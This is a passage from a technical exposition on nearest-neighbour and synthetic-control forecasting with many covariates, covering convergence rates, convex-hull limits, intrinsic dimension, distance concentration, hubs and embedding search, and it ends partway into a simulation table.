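The exponents are reliable, but the values of K are rough because making the two terms equal doesn't exactly minimise their sum. With ten covariates, the sum is smallest at about K = 12, where it is 0.50, compared with 0.63 at K = 3. In high dimensions, extra neighbours add little bias because they are hardly any farther away than the first few. The best K also depends on the ratio of noise to slope, and can fall to one if the outcome changes steeply and the noise is small.

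Jiang (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Uniform Rates of Consistency for k-NN Regression*, proved a version of this result that holds for finite samples and for all targets at once, though its error bound is larger by a logarithmic factor. The theorem requires K to be at least 256·d·log²(4/δ)·log n, where δ is the allowed probability of failure, and at most a fraction of n. With one covariate and δ = 0.05, no K meets both conditions unless the file has more than 100,000 cases. The proof therefore shows how the error shrinks as data accumulate, but it gives no guarantee for smaller files.

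Adding a covariate can still improve a forecast. A useful one explains part of what was previously noise, which lowers the error that no choice of weights could remove. At n = 1,000, going from two covariates to three raises the squared bias and the variance by about 0.03 each, so the third covariate must remove at least a few per cent of the noise variance to offset these increases. A covariate unrelated to the outcome removes none of the noise and still increases the distance to the nearest neighbours.

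### Why no other method escapes

Stone (1980), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Estimators*, showed that no method can improve on the rate n^(−2/(d+2)) that plain averages achieve. Stone (1982), in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, extended the result to the error over a whole region.

A rough version of the argument divides the covariate space into about h^(−d) small cubes of side h. Suppose the outcome function has a bump in each cube, pointing up or down at random and independently of the others, so that cases in one cube don't help with forecasts in another. If the function can change by at most one per unit of distance, the bump's height can be about h. Each cube holds about nhᵈ cases, so the average of their outcomes has a noise variance of 1/(nhᵈ). When this is as large as h², the data can't reliably show which way the bump points,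 and any forecast in that cube will often be wrong by about h. The two quantities are equal at h = n^(−1/(d+2)), which leaves a squared error of about n^(−2/(d+2)). With ten covariates and 1,000 cases, this gives about 316 cubes with roughly three cases in each.

This is a worst-case result. For every method there is some function, changing no faster than allowed, on which the method does this badly. The outcome a forecaster actually faces may be much easier to predict.

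Weighting near cases more heavily improves the forecast slightly. Samworth (2011), in *Optimal weighted nearest neighbour classifiers*, derived the best non-negative weights for classification, where the error splits into the same variance and squared-bias terms. If the densities are smooth enough, the excess error over the best possible rule falls as n^(−4/(d+4)), with or without these weights. This is faster than n^(−2/(d+2)) because neighbours on opposite sides of the target partly cancel each other's errors. The optimal weights reduce the excess error only by a constant factor. The reduction is largest with four covariates, at just over 8 per cent, stays above 5 per cent up to fifteen, and then shrinks towards zero.

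The gain is so small because the weights add little to the effective number of cases. With four covariates, Samworth's weights cover 63 per cent more cases than the best unweighted K, but the added cases are far away and get little weight, so the formula for the weights implies an effective number only about 9 per cent higher. Kpotufe (2011), in *k-NN Regression Adapts to Local Intrinsic Dimension*, reached a similar conclusion for regression. Replacing equal weights with a weight curve over the K neighbours changes the variance term in the error bound by a constant factor but does not change the exponent.

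Nearest-neighbour Gaussian process regression, a more elaborate scheme, has the same limit. Its weights depend on the distances among the neighbours as well as their distances from the target, so that two nearly identical neighbours don't count twice. Allison, Maciazek and Stephenson (2026) proved in *The Theory and Practice of Highly Scalable Gaussian Process Regression* that this method attains Stone's rate when the number of neighbours grows at the right speed. If the number stays fixed at K, the expected squared error approaches σ²(1 + 1/K) as the file grows. They also proved that the settings of the weight curve matter less and less as data accumulate.

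### Smoothness and structure

Stone's bound depends on how smooth the outcome function is. For a function of d covariates with p well-behaved derivatives, the best achievable squared error is of order n^(−2p/(2p+d)), so a squared error of 0.01 takes 10^(2+d/p) cases. With ten covariates, that is a trillion cases for p = 1, ten million for p = 2 and 10,000 for p = 5. Because the number of cases depends on the ratio d/p, a very smooth function of ten covariates can be as easy to learn as a rough function of two.

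But an average with non-negative weights can't exploit smoothness beyond p = 2. Suppose averaging within a radius r gives a bias of cr², so that averaging within 2r gives 4cr². Taking 4/3 of the first average and subtracting 1/3 of the second cancels this bias. The farther cases then have negative weights. Samworth proved that such weights can bring the rate arbitrarily close to 1/n if the densities are smooth enough, but warned that the advantage probably appears only in rather large samples. Negative weights also allow a forecast to fall outside the range of past outcomes.

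Fitting a polynomial to the neighbours achieves the same cancellation, but it needs at least as many neighbours as the polynomial has coefficients. A quadratic in ten covariates has 66 coefficients. With 1,000 evenly spread cases, such a fit is hardly local, because a cube holding 66 of them spans 76 per cent of each covariate's range.

Assumptions about structure can reduce error far more. If the outcome is linear in ten covariates, ordinary regression on 1,000 cases has an average estimation error of about 11σ²/1,000, or 0.011 with σ = 1, compared with 0.32 for each of the two error terms in the table. If only two of the ten covariates matter and the forecaster knows which, dropping the others restores the two-covariate rate. But if the assumption is wrong, the resulting error does not shrink with more data.

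### Averaging over many targets

Economists often use nearest neighbours to estimate an average over many targets, such as the average effect of a job-training programme on its participants. They match each participant to one or a few similar people who did not take part. The noise in individual matches then largely averages out, so K can be as low as one. Viel (2026), in *Nearest-neighbour matching on unbounded supports and covariate shift transfer*, gives a bound for estimates of this type. With m targets, n past cases and an outcome that changes at a limited rate, the mean squared error is at most a constant times

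1/m + 1/n + (K/n)^(2/d)

for two or more covariates. The first two terms are noise, and do not depend on K. The last is squared bias, which is smallest at K = 1.

Averaging over targets reduces the bias only if the errors cancel. Often they don't, since participants may, for instance, be systematically poorer than their matches. Abadie and Imbens (2002), in *Simple and Bias-Corrected Matching Estimators for Average Treatment Effects*, showed that with more than one continuous covariate, the bias may shrink no faster than the noise, which falls as 1/√n. With n = 1,000, ten covariates and constants again set to one, the bias bound is 0.50 and the noise is about 0.03. A confidence interval that allows only for noise could be far too narrow. The published version, *Large Sample Properties of Matching Estimators for Average Treatment Effects* (2006), suggests that this widely used method had so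 little theory behind it because the standard large-sample approximations don't apply when the number of matches is fixed.

### Getting inside the convex hull

Synthetic control doesn't need donors close to the target, but it can match the target exactly only if the target lies in the donors' convex hull, which also becomes rare as covariates are added.

The simplest obstacle is a shortage of donors. Two donors span a line segment, three span a triangle, and in general n donors span at most n − 1 dimensions. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) points out that when covariates outnumber cases, a new point will almost never fall in the convex hull of the cases.

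Having more donors than covariates is not enough either. Suppose that the covariates are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and variance one. A typical target then lies about √d from the mean, where d is the number of covariates. The donors' positions along the line from the mean to the target also follow a normal distribution with variance one. The target is outside the hull unless some donor lies at least as far out in that direction. With ten covariates, a typical target is 3.2 standard deviations out, and fewer than one donor in a thousand lies that far out. The forecaster therefore needs about 1,300 donors to expect one, compared with about 80 for five covariates and 260,000 for twenty. These numbers are minimums because the target must have donors on all sides to be inside the hull.

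Imre Bárány and Zoltán Füredi proved a related result in 1988 for points spread evenly over a ball. As the dimension d grows, a set with clearly fewer than about 2^(d/2) points will almost certainly have no point inside the hull of the others. That threshold is about 1,000 points for d = 20 and a million for d = 40. Points inside the hull start to appear only around this threshold, and covering most new targets takes many more data points. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) collects several similar theorems and concludes that new samples are unlikely to fall within the hull of high-dimensional data.

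Targets near the centre are much easier to enclose. A formula that J. G. Wendel published in 1962 gives an even chance of enclosing a point when the donors are scattered symmetrically around it and there are twice as many donors as covariates, such as 20 donors for ten covariates. But forecasters often most want help with unusual cases. With a few dozen donors and ten independent covariates, synthetic control will usually end up on the edge of the hull, with some extrapolation error. The forecaster can at least see the mismatch by comparing the donors' averaged covariates with the target's.

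### Intrinsic dimension

The calculations so far assume that cases vary freely in every direction, but real covariates are usually related to one another. Suppose a forecaster describes each day by 24 hourly temperatures, and days differ mainly in average temperature and in the swing from night to afternoon. The data then lie close to a two-dimensional surface in a 24-dimensional space. The number of cases within a small radius r of the target grows roughly as r², whereas with 24 independent covariates it would grow as r²⁴.

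The exponent in this relationship is the intrinsic dimension, s. Kpotufe proved that s can replace d in the error rate for nearest-neighbour regression, which becomes n^(−2/(s+2)), and that no method can improve on this rate for every outcome function of limited steepness. With 20 covariates and an intrinsic dimension of three, reaching an error of 0.01 takes about 10⁵ cases instead of 10²². The forecaster does not need to know that the surface exists. The best K depends on s, but Kpotufe also gives a rule that nearly attains the rate without an estimate of s. The rule chooses K at each target based on how quickly the neighbours' distances grow.

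Intrinsic dimension can vary within a dataset, and Kpotufe's result uses the dimension near the target. This can be low even when the dataset is complicated overall, as when data lie along a curve that winds through much of the space. The result also covers sparse data, in which each case has only a few non-zero covariates, even if these differ between cases.

Adding an independent covariate raises the intrinsic dimension by one, even if the covariate is unrelated to the outcome. Adding yesterday's temperature in Fahrenheit to a file that already has it in Celsius leaves the intrinsic dimension unchanged, but gives temperature more influence on the distance.

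Gao and colleagues checked the idea in a simulation with 20 observed covariates generated from either three or five underlying ones. They counted how many cases fell within various distances of a target and estimated the exponent from how fast the count grew with distance. The estimates were about 2.8 for three underlying covariates and 4.8 for five, almost exactly what theory predicts at those distances.

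They made similar estimates for windows of 512 past time steps from six real datasets, including electricity use and weather. Estimates based on the growth in the number of cases put the dimension between about 2 and 5.5. Estimates based on how neighbour distances changed with K/n, which should reflect the same quantity, ranged from about 4 to 11.5 and were roughly one and a half to three times as high on all six datasets. Both are far below 512, so the real data seem to vary in relatively few directions, but the disagreement makes it unwise to use either number in the rate.

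Measurement error limits the benefit. Independent error in every covariate scatters the data around the surface, so at distances smaller than the typical error, the data vary in all d directions. More data then bring the neighbours closer at the fast rate only until their distance is comparable to the measurement error.

A low intrinsic dimension helps less with exact synthetic control fits, because a curved surface can have few dimensions and still leave every target outside the hull. For example, forecasters often code the time of year as a position on a circle, so that December is next to January. The circle has an intrinsic dimension of one, so a target soon has close neighbours as donors are added. But no point on a circle is a weighted average of other points on it, so an exact match always requires a donor from the same time of year. Having donors throughout the year still keeps the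 mismatch small.

### When past cases depend on one another

Most of these theorems assume independent cases, whereas successive days or months in a time series resemble each other. This could matter a great deal, because a thousand consecutive hours might contain only a few distinct situations. But Gao and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the average distance to the Kth neighbour is still of order (K/n)^(1/s) for dependent cases.

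The proof uses the fact that the Kth neighbour is farther away than r exactly when fewer than K cases lie within r. If the cases are independent, the number within r follows a binomial distribution. For a time series, Gao and colleagues cut the series into blocks whose length is proportional to log n and discard every second block. The gaps make the remaining blocks nearly independent, so the count is still predictable, though less so than with independent cases. Dependence therefore makes the distance more variable without changing its exponent.

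The main conditions are these:

- Every observation has the same distribution, which rules out a trend.
- Dependence fades exponentially. For any event up to one date and any event at least m steps later, the probability of both differs from the product of their separate probabilities by at most e^(−γm), for some positive γ.
- The share of cases expected within a small radius r of the target lies between two fixed multiples of rˢ.
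- K is at least some multiple of log n, and at most a small share of n.

The last condition is hard to meet with many covariates. At n = 1,000, log n is about 7, which is more than the K of 3 in the table for ten covariates. Gao and colleagues don't claim that the condition is necessary, and the lower bound on the distance holds without it. For forecasting, a more important limitation is that the theorem applies to a target fixed in advance. In practice, the target is usually the latest stretch of the same series, so it depends on the recent cases. Covering such targets requires a stronger result that holds for many possible targets at once.

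The simulations show how much dependence is too much. Gao and colleagues generated series with one, three and five covariates from three types of model, each with weak, medium and strong dependence. They then measured how neighbour distances changed with K/n. For each series, they also calculated an effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would estimate the series' mean equally well. (This describes the whole file, unlike the effective number of cases, which describes the weights in one forecast.)

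With one covariate and 6,400 observations, every model with an effective sample size above about 2,500 matched the predicted exponent as closely as independent data did, with an error of around 3 per cent. The models that clearly departed from it all had effective sample sizes of 90 or less. In one of the three types of model, the dependence came from a hidden factor. The effective sample size was 2,652 when the factor's correlation from one step to the next was 0.6, but only 85 when it was 0.98. No model had an effective sample size between 90 and 2,500, so the simulations don't show where the formula starts to fail. Many economic and weather series are highly persistent, and several thousand observations of one may give an effective sample size in the range where the formula starts to fail.

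The theorem also covers only distances, not the correlated noise of neighbours from the same week. Requiring neighbours to be spaced apart in time would reduce that correlation but also make them less similar to the target.

### Targets where past cases are rare or absent

All the rates above slow down if the targets tend to fall where past cases are sparse. *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift* (Zamolodtchikov, 2026) measures this with an index γ*, which is smaller when more targets lie where past cases have low density. For an outcome that changes at a limited rate, the squared error falls as n^(−γ*) or n^(−2/(d+2)), whichever is slower, apart from logarithmic factors. A version of nearest-neighbour regression that adjusts K to the local density attains this rate.

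With one covariate, suppose the past cases and the targets both follow exponential distributions, but the targets' mean is four times as large. Then γ* is 1/4, and reaching an error of 0.01 takes about 10⁸ cases instead of 1,000. If the targets' mean is only twice as large, γ* is 1/2 and it takes 10⁴ cases. With ten covariates, the usual exponent is already 1/6, so neither shift would slow the rate further if γ* had the same values.

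More data don't solve the problem when the target lies outside the range that past cases can come from. Gao and colleagues proved that the distance to the Kth neighbour then converges to the distance between the target and the nearest edge of that range, so the bias need not disappear. Their proof allows dependence to fade more slowly than the (K/n)^(1/s) result does, and requires only that K be a vanishing share of n. In the made-up electricity example, where the next month's demand rises by 56 GWh for each unit of current demand, the forecast for a target one unit above anything the system can have recorded would be at least 56 GWh too low, other things equal, however many years of similar data were added.

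Similarity weighting and synthetic control have the same problem, since their forecasts also stay within the range of past outcomes. When the neighbours are beyond a set radius, Viel's estimator records a zero instead of using them, on the grounds that distant cases carry no relevant information about a general smooth function. The zero is tolerable when averaging over many targets but useless as a forecast of one. A forecaster with a single unprecedented target has to extrapolate with a formula or redefine the covariates so that the target resembles some past cases, as Dudek and Pełka did for rising electricity demand.

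## When distance stops being informative

Adding covariates can spoil a forecast from similar cases in two ways. The nearest cases may be too far from the target for their outcomes to be a good guide, or the distances may become so nearly equal that the ranking of the cases is close to arbitrary. If the past cases lie at distances of 5, 20 and 80, the nearest may be a poor match, but it is clearly the nearest. If they lie at 4.00, 4.01 and 4.02, a small measurement error can change their order.

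The ranking of neighbours can still be right when their distances are nearly equal. It fails when the added covariates contribute more noise than information about which cases are similar, most often because those covariates are irrelevant.

### The concentration theorem

Distance concentration is the tendency of all distances from a target to become nearly equal, relative to their size, as the number of covariates grows. Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues, in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, gave a general condition for it in 1999. Let D be the distance between a random target and a random past case, and keep the number of past cases, n, fixed while the number of covariates, d, grows. If

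Var(D) / (E[D])² → 0

then the ratio of the farthest distance to the nearest goes to one. More exactly, for any ε > 0, the probability that the farthest case is at most 1 + ε times as far away as the nearest goes to one. The same holds if squared distance, or any other positive power of D, meets the condition.

The proof starts by dividing every distance by the mean distance, so that the rescaled distances have a mean of one and a variance that goes to zero. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that one of them differs from one by more than δ is at most its variance divided by δ². The chance that at least one of the n distances does so is at most n times that bound, which still goes to zero because n is fixed. If none does, all of them lie between 1 − δ and 1 + δ, so the ratio of the largest to the smallest is at most (1 + δ)/(1 − δ), which can be made as close to one as desired by choosing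 a small enough δ.

Independent covariates spread evenly between 0 and 1 show how fast distance becomes less informative as covariates are added. For two random cases, the squared difference in one covariate has a mean of 1/6 and a variance of 7/180. With d covariates, the squared distance is the sum of d such terms, so its mean is d/6 and its variance is 7d/180. At d = 100, the mean is 16.7 and the standard deviation is 1.97, or 12 per cent of the mean. Taking the square root roughly halves the relative variation, so the standard deviation of the distance is about 6 per cent of its mean.

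| Covariates | Mean distance | Standard deviation | Standard deviation as share of mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 71% |
| 10 | 1.27 | 0.24 | 19% |
| 100 | 4.08 | 0.24 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 12.9 | 0.24 | 2% |

The spread hardly changes in absolute terms. Contrast disappears because the typical distance grows as √d while the spread stays the same.

Distances can concentrate even when the covariates are correlated or differ in variance. In one of Beyer and colleagues' examples, each covariate is half the previous one plus a new random part, so every pair is correlated, and the distances still concentrate. In another, the covariates are independent and normal, and the ith has variance 1/i. Later covariates eventually outweigh the first few, so the distances concentrate here too, but very slowly. The distance varies by about 17 per cent of its mean with 100 covariates, and by 6 per cent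 with around a million.

### When distances keep their contrast

The theorem's condition fails if all the covariates are copies of one another. The cases then lie on a line, and each extra copy stretches all distances by the same factor, leaving their ratios unchanged. The condition also fails when a few underlying quantities generate all the covariates without noise. The cases then lie on a low-dimensional surface, whose dimension is called the intrinsic dimension of the data.

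Distance can also remain informative when past cases form tight groups. If the target belongs to one of these groups, the group's other members are clearly nearer to it than all other cases. Distances within the group may still be nearly equal, so Beyer and colleagues recommend returning the whole group instead of the single nearest member. A forecaster would therefore set K close to the size of the group. If the target belongs to no group, choosing the nearest group is as uncertain as choosing the nearest case in data without groups.

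Ten years later, Durrant and Kabán proved the converse in *When Is ‘Nearest Neighbor’ Meaningful*. They showed that if the relative variance of the distances does not go to zero, the ratio of the farthest distance to the nearest does not go to one. They assume only that the data set is large enough for the mean distance to fall between the nearest and the farthest.

Durrant and Kabán applied this to covariates that reflect hidden factors plus independent noise. Suppose that a single normal factor with variance one, such as the general state of the weather, affects a share r of the covariates, and that every covariate also has noise with variance s². As d grows, the relative variance of the squared distance approaches

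2r² / (r + s²)²

With s² = 1 and all covariates affected, the limit is 0.5, so the standard deviation of the squared distance is 71 per cent of its mean however many covariates are added. If a tenth of the covariates are affected, it is 13 per cent. If the number affected stays at ten, r falls towards zero as others are added, and so does the contrast. Distances therefore stay distinct only if the number of relevant covariates grows in proportion to the total. Durrant and Kabán say real data often fail to meet this condition.

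The number of hidden factors doesn't by itself determine whether distances concentrate. Durrant and Kabán give examples in which that number grows without limit and the distances still don't concentrate, because many covariates remain strongly correlated with each other.

### Measuring relative contrast

The ratio of farthest to nearest distance depends on the most extreme case in the file. He, Kumar and Chang (2012), in *On the Difficulty of Nearest Neighbor Search*, instead define relative contrast as the mean distance divided by the nearest distance. A value of one means that the nearest case is no closer than a typical one. For independent covariates and Euclidean distance, their approximation reduces to

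relative contrast ≈ 1 / √(1 − zσ′)

when d is large. Here σ′ is the standard deviation of the squared distance divided by its mean, and z is how many standard deviations below the mean the smallest of n normal values typically lies. This is about 3.1 for 1,000 cases and 4.8 for a million.

With 100 uniform covariates, the relative contrast is 1.26 for 1,000 cases and 1.51 for a million. With 1,000 covariates, the corresponding values are 1.06 and 1.10. The contrast would grow without bound with unlimited data, but a thousandfold increase in cases raises it only slightly when there are many independent covariates. Using more neighbours lowers the contrast. With 1,000 cases and 100 covariates, the 50th-nearest neighbour is only about 10 per cent closer than a typical case.

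He and colleagues also measured the contrast in four collections of 95,000 image descriptions. It was 4.2 with 128 covariates, 1.8 with 384, 4.8 with 1,382 (colour histograms) and 1.7 with 10,000. For 10,000 independent uniform covariates, the formula gives 1.03. The number of covariates is a poor guide to contrast in real data, partly because covariates are correlated and partly because most values were zero in the two sets with the most covariates. Beyer and colleagues advise checking the distances for a sample of typical targets before relying on nearest neighbours.

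### Whether the ranking is right

Low contrast would not matter if the nearest case on file were still the one most like the target. Vandaele, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *The Curse Revisited*, treat each recorded covariate as a true value plus independent noise, and ask how often the noise changes which of two past cases is nearer. Let a be the target's true distance from the correct neighbour and b its true distance from a rival. For large d, the chance of ranking them correctly is approximately

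Φ( (b² − a²) / √(2d(μ₄ + 3σ⁴) + 8σ²(a² + b² − c)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, σ² and μ₄ are the averages of the noise's second and fourth powers, and c is the dot product of the two vectors from the cases to the target. The formula requires symmetric noise and no single covariate that dominates the distances.

With normal noise of variance one, μ₄ is 3. If the correct neighbour is truly identical to the target and the rival is at a squared distance of 4, the expression inside Φ becomes 4/√(12d + 32). The chance of a correct ranking falls from 63 per cent with 10 covariates to 55 per cent with 100 and 51 per cent with 1,000, which is barely better than guessing.

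Noise adds about 2d to both squared distances, which pushes their ratio towards one but doesn't affect which is larger. Noise can change the ranking only through the difference between its two contributions, which has a standard deviation of about √(12d). As d grows, the ranking therefore becomes reliable if the true gap in squared distance, b² − a², grows faster than √d, and random if it grows more slowly.

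The table compares a gap fixed at 4 with one that grows as d^0.75. The "extra distance" is how much farther away the rival appears, on average, once the noise is included.

| Covariates | Fixed gap: correct ranking | Fixed gap: extra distance | Growing gap: correct ranking | Growing gap: extra distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63% | 10% | 67% | 13% |
| 100 | 55% | 1% | 80% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 51% | 0.1% | 94% | 4% |
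| 10,000 | 50% | 0.01% | 99.7% | 2.5% |

As the gap grows, contrast falls steadily towards zero while the ranking becomes almost perfect. Vandaele and colleagues confirmed this pattern in simulations with 5,000 random draws of the noise. Concentration alone therefore does not show that the neighbours are wrong.

The result covers only two past cases, but a forecaster usually has many more. A correct neighbour that is closer than each rival 80 per cent of the time is unlikely to be the closest of a thousand cases. Noise correlated across covariates, such as an error in calibrating a weather station, would also cancel less than the formula assumes.

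Compressing the covariates first may not help when the signal is weak. Vandaele and colleagues placed 25 points along a line, added noise in up to 10,000 dimensions and tried to recover their order with six common dimension-reduction methods, including principal components. Five of the six improved with more dimensions when the gap grew faster than √d and got worse when it grew more slowly. The sixth, a neural network, had trouble converging in high dimensions. Larger samples helped some methods, including principal components, but only delayed the decline.

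### Irrelevant covariates

An irrelevant covariate adds variation to every distance without widening the gap between truly similar and dissimilar cases. In the fixed-gap columns of the table, the forecaster adds hundreds of irrelevant covariates to a few useful ones, and the ranking of cases by distance gets closer to random.

Houle, Kriegel and colleagues, in *Can Shared-Neighbor Distances Defeat the Curse of Dimensionality?*, separated this effect from loss of contrast. They generated 10,000 cases in 100 groups, with between 10 and 640 covariates, and tested whether ranking the other cases by their distance from a given case put members of its own group first. Contrast fell both in the series where every covariate helped to distinguish the groups and in the series where only the first ten did and the rest were random.

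When every covariate in the experiment was relevant, adding more could make the groups easier to separate, but when only ten of the 640 were relevant, the ranking score stayed below 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same loss of contrast can therefore accompany good or bad rankings. The experiment used groups instead of continuous outcomes, so it doesn't show how large a forecast error would be.

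Forecasters can't always tell which covariates are relevant, and they can't find out from the distances alone. They need to check whether cases that are close together also have similar outcomes, as Dudek did with Polish electricity loads.

### Effects on the forecasts

If the ranking by distance is close to random, nearest-neighbour regression averages K nearly arbitrary cases. Suppose outcomes have variance V around their overall mean. Forecasting that mean for every target has an expected squared error of V. Averaging K random cases has an expected squared error of V(1 + 1/K), which is 20 per cent higher at K = 5 and twice as high at K = 1. The best choice is then to average the whole file, which makes no use of the covariates.

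Similarity weighting has a further problem because its weights depend on the sizes of the distances as well as their order. With 1,000 cases and 100 uniform covariates, the two nearest cases might have distances of 3.3 and 3.4, and a typical case 4.1. The table gives the Gaussian weights of these cases relative to the nearest one.

| Bandwidth | Distance 3.3 | Distance 3.4 | Distance 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
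| 4 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.05 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.005 | 0 |

At a bandwidth of 4, close to the typical distance, the weights are almost equal, so the forecast is close to the overall mean. The effective number of cases is about 997 out of 1,000. At a bandwidth of 0.25, the nearest case has about 200 times the weight of the next, although it is only 3 per cent closer. If noise or irrelevant covariates caused that 3 per cent difference, the forecast follows an arbitrary case.

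With a bandwidth of 1, the effective number of cases is still over 400. A typical case gets only a twentieth of the nearest one's weight, but there are hundreds of such cases, and together they outweigh the few near ones. A fixed cut-off radius is at least as hard to set as a bandwidth, because a small change can take it from including almost no cases to including almost all of them. A fixed K avoids this difficulty because it uses only the order of the distances.

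Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Nadaraya-Watson kernel smoothing as a random energy model*, used methods from statistical physics to find where flat weights give way to concentrated ones. They studied cases spread evenly over a sphere of radius √d, with noiseless outcomes that depend on a single direction, and let n grow exponentially with d. In their model, the change happens at the bandwidth h for which

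1/h² = n^(2/d) · √(1 − n^(−2/d))

When the bandwidth h is above a threshold, the weight is spread over exponentially many cases, and the forecast depends on h but not on the total number of cases. When h is below the threshold, a few cases have nearly all the weight. With 100 covariates and 22,000 cases, the threshold is about 1.4, a tenth of the typical distance of 14.

Their result also shows how far the forecasts shrink towards the average. If the outcome is linear, the forecast's deviation from the average is the true deviation multiplied by a factor between zero and one. This factor rises as the bandwidth narrows, until it reaches √(1 − n^(−2/d)) at the threshold, and then stops rising. In the example with 100 covariates, the maximum is 0.43, so a target whose true value is 10 units above average gets a forecast at most 4.3 units above. Reaching a factor of 0.9 takes about 4,000 cases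 with 10 covariates, 16 million with 20 and 10³⁶ with 100. The formula is exact only as d goes to infinity, so the figure for 10 covariates is rough. In simulations with up to 200 covariates and 485 million cases, the results moved towards the predicted values as d grew.

Synthetic control doesn't rank donors by distance, so near-equal distances don't affect it directly. Irrelevant covariates still affect it unless the forecaster gives them little importance in the fit, because the donor weights must match them along with the useful covariates.

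### Hubs

A hub is a case that is among the K nearest neighbours of very many others. Cases appear in K neighbour lists on average, and with few covariates most appear in about K. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) showed in *Hubs in Space* that these counts become very uneven as covariates are added. They used 10,000 random cases with K = 5 and measured the skewness of the counts, which is zero for a symmetric distribution and large when a few cases have very high counts. With uniformly distributed covariates, skewness rose from 0.12 for 3 covariates to 1.5 for 20 and 5.4 for 100. With normally distributed covariates, it reached 19 for 100 covariates.

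Hubs are cases near the centre of the data. For a given target, the squared distance to a past case depends partly on the case's distance from the centre, which is the same for every target, and partly on its direction from the centre relative to the target's. The first part accounts for a third of the variation in squared distance if the covariates are independent and normal, and a sixth if they are independent and uniform. With few covariates, a target usually has some past cases close by, and these are its nearest neighbours whether or not they are central. Once there are many covariates, no case is close, and central cases are more likely than others to be among the nearest neighbours of almost any target.

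Radovanović and colleagues found the same tendency in 50 real datasets. The skewness of the neighbour counts had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the number of covariates and 0.80 with an estimate of intrinsic dimension. Shuffling each covariate separately, which destroys the correlations between them, made the counts more skewed in most of the high-dimensional sets. In the many real datasets that consist of several clusters, hubs tend to be near the cluster centres.

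Hubs cause a few outcomes to enter a large share of all forecasts. If a hub's outcome was unusual or recorded wrongly, the error spreads to many forecasts and doesn't average out across them. Other cases appear in almost no neighbour lists, so part of the data goes unused. Counting how often each case appears in the lists is an easy way to check for both problems.

### Other distance formulas

Euclidean distance belongs to a family of formulas that take the absolute difference between two cases on each covariate, raise it to a power p, add up the results and take the pth root. Euclidean distance has p = 2, and Manhattan distance, the sum of absolute differences, has p = 1. Hinneburg, Aggarwal and Keim (2000), in *What is the nearest neighbor in high dimensional spaces?*, proved that the gap between the farthest and nearest distances is proportional to d^(1/p − 1/2), where d is the number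 of covariates. As covariates are added, the gap grows as √d for Manhattan distance, stays about constant for Euclidean distance and shrinks towards zero for p of 3 or more. Even for Manhattan distance, the ratio of farthest to nearest distance still goes to one, because the nearest distance grows in proportion to d, which is faster than the gap grows.

Values of p below one give still more contrast, and some researchers have recommended them for this reason. Mirkes and Allohibi (2020), in *Fractional norms and quasinorms do not help to overcome the curse of dimensionality*, confirmed the higher contrast but found no statistically significant difference in nearest-neighbour classification performance between p = 2, 1 and 0.5. The worst-performing distance formula also varied between datasets. Higher contrast does not by itself improve anything, since squaring every distance raises a ratio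 of 1.05 to about 1.10 but does not change the ranking.

Houle and colleagues tested a different measure, which counts the nearest neighbours two cases share. It often improved the rankings considerably, especially when the neighbour lists were about as long as the number of cases in each group. But it helped only if the original distance already separated the groups to some degree. With ten relevant covariates out of 640, the original distance separated them too little for the new measure to help.

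Changing which covariates enter the distance addresses the cause more directly. Hinneburg and colleagues proposed choosing them separately for each target, looking for a combination in which past cases cluster tightly around it. This makes sense when different covariates matter for different targets, but the method doesn't use the outcomes, so a tight cluster may be unrelated to what the forecaster wants to predict. Among the many possible combinations of 100 covariates, some will also look clustered by chance. Learning the distance from past outcomes ties it to what is being predicted, although it can still overfit.

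### Why embedding search still works

Modern search systems seem to contradict the theorem. They use a neural network to represent each text or image as an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and successfully retrieve the nearest ones. Lopez Fune (2026), in *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces*, simulated such a search with 500 random points in 2 to 10,000 dimensions. As the dimension grew, the gap between the best and second-best match shrank, small disturbances changed the best match more often, and hubs became more common. But the coordinates were independent random numbers, for which concentration is expected. Lopez Fune notes that the structure of real embeddings could weaken or strengthen these effects.

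Lakshman, Munyampirwa and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality*, proved that contrast survives in embeddings whose coordinates are mostly zero if two conditions hold, along with some technical ones. A few coordinates must account for most of each embedding's size, and different embeddings must often share those coordinates. In their simulations, neither condition was enough by itself.

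They also studied systems that represent each document by several embeddings. Averaging all the distances between a query's embeddings and a document's can destroy contrast. In one test, every document contained pairs of exactly opposite embeddings, so the similarities cancelled and all documents appeared equally far away. Matching each of the query's embeddings to the closest one in the document preserved contrast. A forecaster who averages a day's 24 hourly loads before comparing days runs a similar risk, because days with quite different patterns can have the same average.

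Another of their theorems concerns filters, such as a search restricted to products with free shipping. If the system adds a large enough penalty to the distance of every item that fails the filter, the resulting distances have contrast even when the original ones have none. The penalty separates items that pass from items that fail, but it does not change the distances among those that pass. Dudek's rule of allowing only neighbours from the same day of the week acts as an infinite penalty of this kind. A Monday's neighbours are then always Mondays, but which Mondays are chosen still depends on the distances between load curves.

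## What simulations show

The proofs give rates and limits, but most omit the constants needed to calculate the error with, say, 1,000 past cases. Simulations estimate that error, but only for the data and outcome function the researcher chose.

### One neighbour among 1,000 cases

The best-known example comes from *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, a textbook by Trevor Hastie, Robert Tibshirani and Jerome Friedman. *ESL- bias-variance decomposition notes* (Chuang, 2016) describes the design. The simulation has 1,000 past cases spread evenly over a cube in which every covariate runs from −1 to 1. The outcome is exp(−8r²), with no noise, where r is a case's distance from the centre. The target case is at the centre, where the true outcome is 1, and the forecast copies the outcome of the nearest past case.

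The distance to the nearest case has a known distribution, so the bias and variance follow from a short calculation.

| Covariates | Median distance to nearest case | Average forecast (truth: 1) | Squared bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.004 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
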